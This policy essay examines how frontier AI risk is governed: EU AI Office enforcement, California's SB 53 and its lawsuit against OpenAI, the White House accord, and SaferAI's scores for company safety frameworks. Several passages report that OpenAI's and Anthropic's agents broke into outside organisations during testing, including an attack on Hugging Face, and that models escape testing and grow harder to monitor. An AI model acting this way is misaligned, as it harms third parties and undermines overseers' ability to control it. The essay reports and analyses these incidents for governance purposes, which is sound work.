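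The European Commission lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI among the signatories of the Code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list. Meta refused to sign because it thought the Code would restrict innovation. Euronews (2025) reported that the Act still applies to Meta.

### How the AI Office has used its powers

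The AI Office, part of the Commission, gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, test models, order a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict or recall a model. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), the maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of up to €600 million.

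*EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains that the Commission can also fine a developer for giving misleading answers or refusing access to a model. Before ordering a developer to act, the Commission usually holds a structured dialogue, during which the developer can offer commitments that the Commission can make binding.

In practice, the Office starts with less formal talks. The European Commission calls these "technical compliance dialogues" its first tool of choice and uses its formal powers if they are not enough. The Office also has few staff. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gives the size of its evaluation unit in July. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation by the think tank Pour Demain for at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

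Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Developers of the most advanced models had to answer extra questions about Article 55. Cornelißen reports that more than 30 companies received requests, most of which had not been in informal contact with the Office. By 10 September, the EU's cybersecurity agency was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's Astra. The next day, a Commission spokesman said that the EU could recall models in extreme cases.

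Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the Office then sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's security incidents, in which the companies' agents had broken into outside organisations during tests. Both companies had already provided documents voluntarily, but the Office found them insufficient.

*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, which of them affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. On 6 December, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that formal investigations could open that month or in January.

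The Act's exemption for research may hinder those investigations. Article 55 covers risks from a model's development, but the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. Some lawyers therefore think the Act doesn't apply to incidents during testing. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

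Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presents the dispute as a test of whether the Act applies at all to models that escape from testing. If it doesn't, the Code can't cover them either, because it isn't allowed to extend the Act's obligations. The EU would then have little legal power over the stage at which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

### California's law and lawsuit

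California's Senate Bill 53 relies mainly on public disclosure. A large developer's framework must cover thresholds, mitigations, cybersecurity and the use of outside assessors. The developer must review the framework every year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days. When it releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a summary of its assessment of catastrophic risks. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days.

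Since developers choose their own thresholds, a company could set a very high one and comply with the law by describing it openly and keeping to it.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) note in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that a developer can be fined up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, but that it is unclear what would count as a violation. Only companies with annual revenue above $500 million have a duty to publish a framework, so the maximum fine per violation is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue.

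The law may also discourage precise promises, because prosecutors could more easily prove that a developer broke a promise to limit successful jailbreaks to 1% than a promise to use "appropriate" safeguards. California reduces this problem somewhat by prohibiting materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but a vague statement is not necessarily misleading.

*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report by Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), says that New York and Illinois have adopted similar rules. A developer may therefore have to explain its safety practices to several states, but these explanations would not settle how much risk is acceptable.

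California also sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*. The state alleges that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. If the court rules on that claim, it may need to judge the safeguards themselves, not only whether OpenAI followed its own framework. The ruling could then help other developers understand what the law requires. But courts usually act after the harm has happened, and the case could take years or end in a settlement that leaves the question open.

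### The White House accord

The US federal government has chosen voluntary commitments. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes a four-point plan that focuses on internal controls and independent audits. Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) reports that the accord also covers oversight by company boards. Euronews' *AI executives sign accord to 'self-police' after White House meeting* (2026) shows that the companies would mostly supervise themselves.

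The White House added deadlines on 3 December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The companies have until 31 December to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The auditors may therefore start work a month before the standards exist, and would probably have to check each company against its own rules in the meantime.

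The usefulness of the audits will depend on what the auditors are allowed to examine. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy provided for a yearly outside review but limited it to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". If a company's rules required two executives to sign a risk assessment before each release, for example, an auditor could confirm that both had signed without checking whether the assessment was sound.

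Auditors can do more if they are allowed to challenge a company's conclusions in public, as METR did when it reviewed Anthropic's risk report. Stelling and colleagues found that none of the twelve frameworks they examined included a commitment to let outside evaluators write their reports without interference.

### How good the frameworks are

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk management, scored the frameworks of twelve companies on 65 criteria, which they adapted from practices in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores for each criterion ranged from 0%, if the framework didn't mention the practice, to 100%, if it met the highest standard. One researcher scored each criterion, and others then checked the scores for consistency. The researchers gave more weight to criteria they considered more important, and scored phrases like "we may consider"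 lower than firm commitments.

The table shows the scores for eight of the twelve companies. "Risk analysis" includes setting a limit on risk, and "best of all" combines the highest score any of the twelve achieved on each criterion.

| Company | Overall | Risk analysis | Mitigations | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 21% | 41% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 28% | 38% | 35% |
| G42 | 24% | 18% | 24% | 38% |
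| Meta | 21% | 27% | 20% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 21% | 27% | 12% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 13% | 28% | 25% |
| xAI | 16% | 21% | 5% | 16% |
| Cohere | 8% | 5% | 12% | 7% |
| Median of all twelve | 18% | 17% | 21% | 20% |
| Best of all | 54% | 39% | 54% | 75% |

A company that copied the best provisions of its competitors' frameworks would score three times the median. Companies could therefore make much of this improvement without new science, especially in governance, where they could borrow methods from older industries. Even this combined framework would score only 39% on risk analysis, which suggests that the whole industry needs to improve in that area.

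Most companies scored below 10% on stating how much risk they would accept. Meta scored highest, at 22%, because it listed the catastrophic outcomes it wanted to prevent. No company combined a probability with a severity, and none explained how it had chosen its limit. Google explicitly set no acceptance criteria for misalignment because it considered its capability levels for that risk exploratory.

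Scores for mitigations were higher but still low. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored highest on safeguards against misuse, at 40% each. The median score for measures against loss of control was 6%. No company gave a measurable target for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks, and none showed in advance that its mitigations would be strong enough to meet its own thresholds.

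These scores measure what companies promise in writing, and a company may do more or less than it promises. xAI, for example, released Grok 4 without a model card, although it had committed to sharing evaluation results. A company could also score well for describing a thorough process and then carry it out badly.

The ranking also depends on the criteria. SaferAI based them on a risk management approach it had previously proposed, and it helped G42 write the framework that came third. Stelling and colleagues put Meta just ahead of Google, whereas AI Lab Watch gave Google 20% and Meta 5%. Small differences between companies therefore mean little. The finding that no company states a proper limit is much more reliable, since anyone can check it by reading the frameworks.

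At least three of the companies, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, have published new documents since the assessment. Anthropic would probably now lose points for dropping its promise to pause and gain some for its regular risk reports. The main finding would still apply, because neither Google nor OpenAI has added a probability to its criteria.

The Future of Life Institute compared companies' 2025 frameworks with the EU Code and found similar gaps. Under Measure 5.1, which covers safety mitigations, it noted that Anthropic described the outcomes its ASL-3 safeguards should achieve but not measurable ways of achieving them. It also noted that OpenAI gave only examples of safeguards and that xAI didn't connect its safeguards to its thresholds. The institute found no public framework from DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud.

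A framework with little detail can still lead to action. The institute reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro reached Google's alert threshold for help with cyberattacks, after which Google tested the model more often and sped up its work on mitigations.

The frameworks that companies give the AI Office may also be more detailed than the public ones. Outsiders may never find out, because the Code requires companies to publish summaries only in limited circumstances, as CSET points out. That makes the AI Office's checks more important. Uuk describes an open letter in which several civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers urge the EU to develop the capacity to verify developers' claims about computing power and test results.

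### Who should decide how much risk is acceptable

California lets developers set the limit, mainly because they know most about their systems. According to Singer and colleagues, this "trust but verify" approach responds to two risks: governments that write detailed rules too early may lock in measures that don't work, and governments that wait for better evidence may expose the public to serious harm. California therefore lets companies design their own risk management, requires them to disclose evidence about it, and gives public bodies the power to check their claims. The evidence can inform stricter rules later.

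The Carnegie report treats the law as incomplete and recommends that California strengthen the organisations that evaluate models, make sure the state receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research.

This approach works well for checking whether a company is telling the truth, but it can't show that the company's limit is reasonable. Suppose a developer accepts a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a pandemic, and an inspector checks its calculations and agrees that the actual risk is 1 in 2,000. The company has been honest and has kept to its limit, but most people would probably still object to the risk. CSET also warns that commercial interests can make companies less cautious when they decide how much risk to impose on society.

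Governments have a better claim to make this decision because they answer to the people who would be harmed. In December 2026, Microsoft called for mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release. It wants governments to set safety standards and to impose stronger limits on AI systems that do AI research as those systems become more autonomous. It argues that some capabilities could become too consequential for a private company to control alone. Legislators should therefore give governments powers in advance, from demanding more information and safeguards up to restricting access to computing power.

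Microsoft's call for such rules is significant because it is a large AI developer, but it also has a commercial interest in them. Mandatory tests for only the most advanced models would mostly delay the companies developing those models, which may more often be Microsoft's competitors than Microsoft itself.

Many governments lack the staff and expertise to review AI models well. A unit of 36 people can't closely examine every important model, and an understaffed regulator may rely on the developers' evidence. A government that sees AI as a race with a foreign rival may also tolerate more risk than its citizens would, and people in other countries have no vote on its decision.

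Independent bodies could provide some of the missing expertise. In a survey cited by Raman and colleagues, many AI experts wanted third parties to set the thresholds. An evaluator like METR can examine and compare several companies, and it has no model to sell. But it is unelected and usually depends on the companies for access. Qualified people also move between independent bodies and the companies they assess. Since the Carnegie report, one of its writers has joined Anthropic and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI.

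Much of the disagreement disappears if different groups make different decisions. Judging how dangerous a model is and whether its safeguards work is a technical task, but engineers' knowledge of the model gives them no special right to decide the political question of how much danger the public should accept. A government could set the limit, the developer could argue that its model stays below it, and an independent evaluator could check that argument for mistakes. UK nuclear regulation divides the work in roughly this way.

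Microsoft's proposal comes close to this arrangement. It combines testing by the developer, qualified third parties and the government, with more outside scrutiny as the risk grows, and leaves the most consequential decisions to the government. The government would still have to choose a limit, even though nobody can yet estimate these risks precisely. But citizens could challenge the government's published limit and vote for candidates who promised to change it, which they can't do with a limit a company sets for itself.

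Different countries might choose different limits, but CSET considers it unlikely that developers would train separate versions of their most expensive models for different markets. If a large market such as the EU set a strict limit, developers might therefore apply many of the same safeguards elsewhere. They could instead keep a model out of that market. People there would then have less access to it but could still suffer from a pandemic or cyberattack that it helped to cause.
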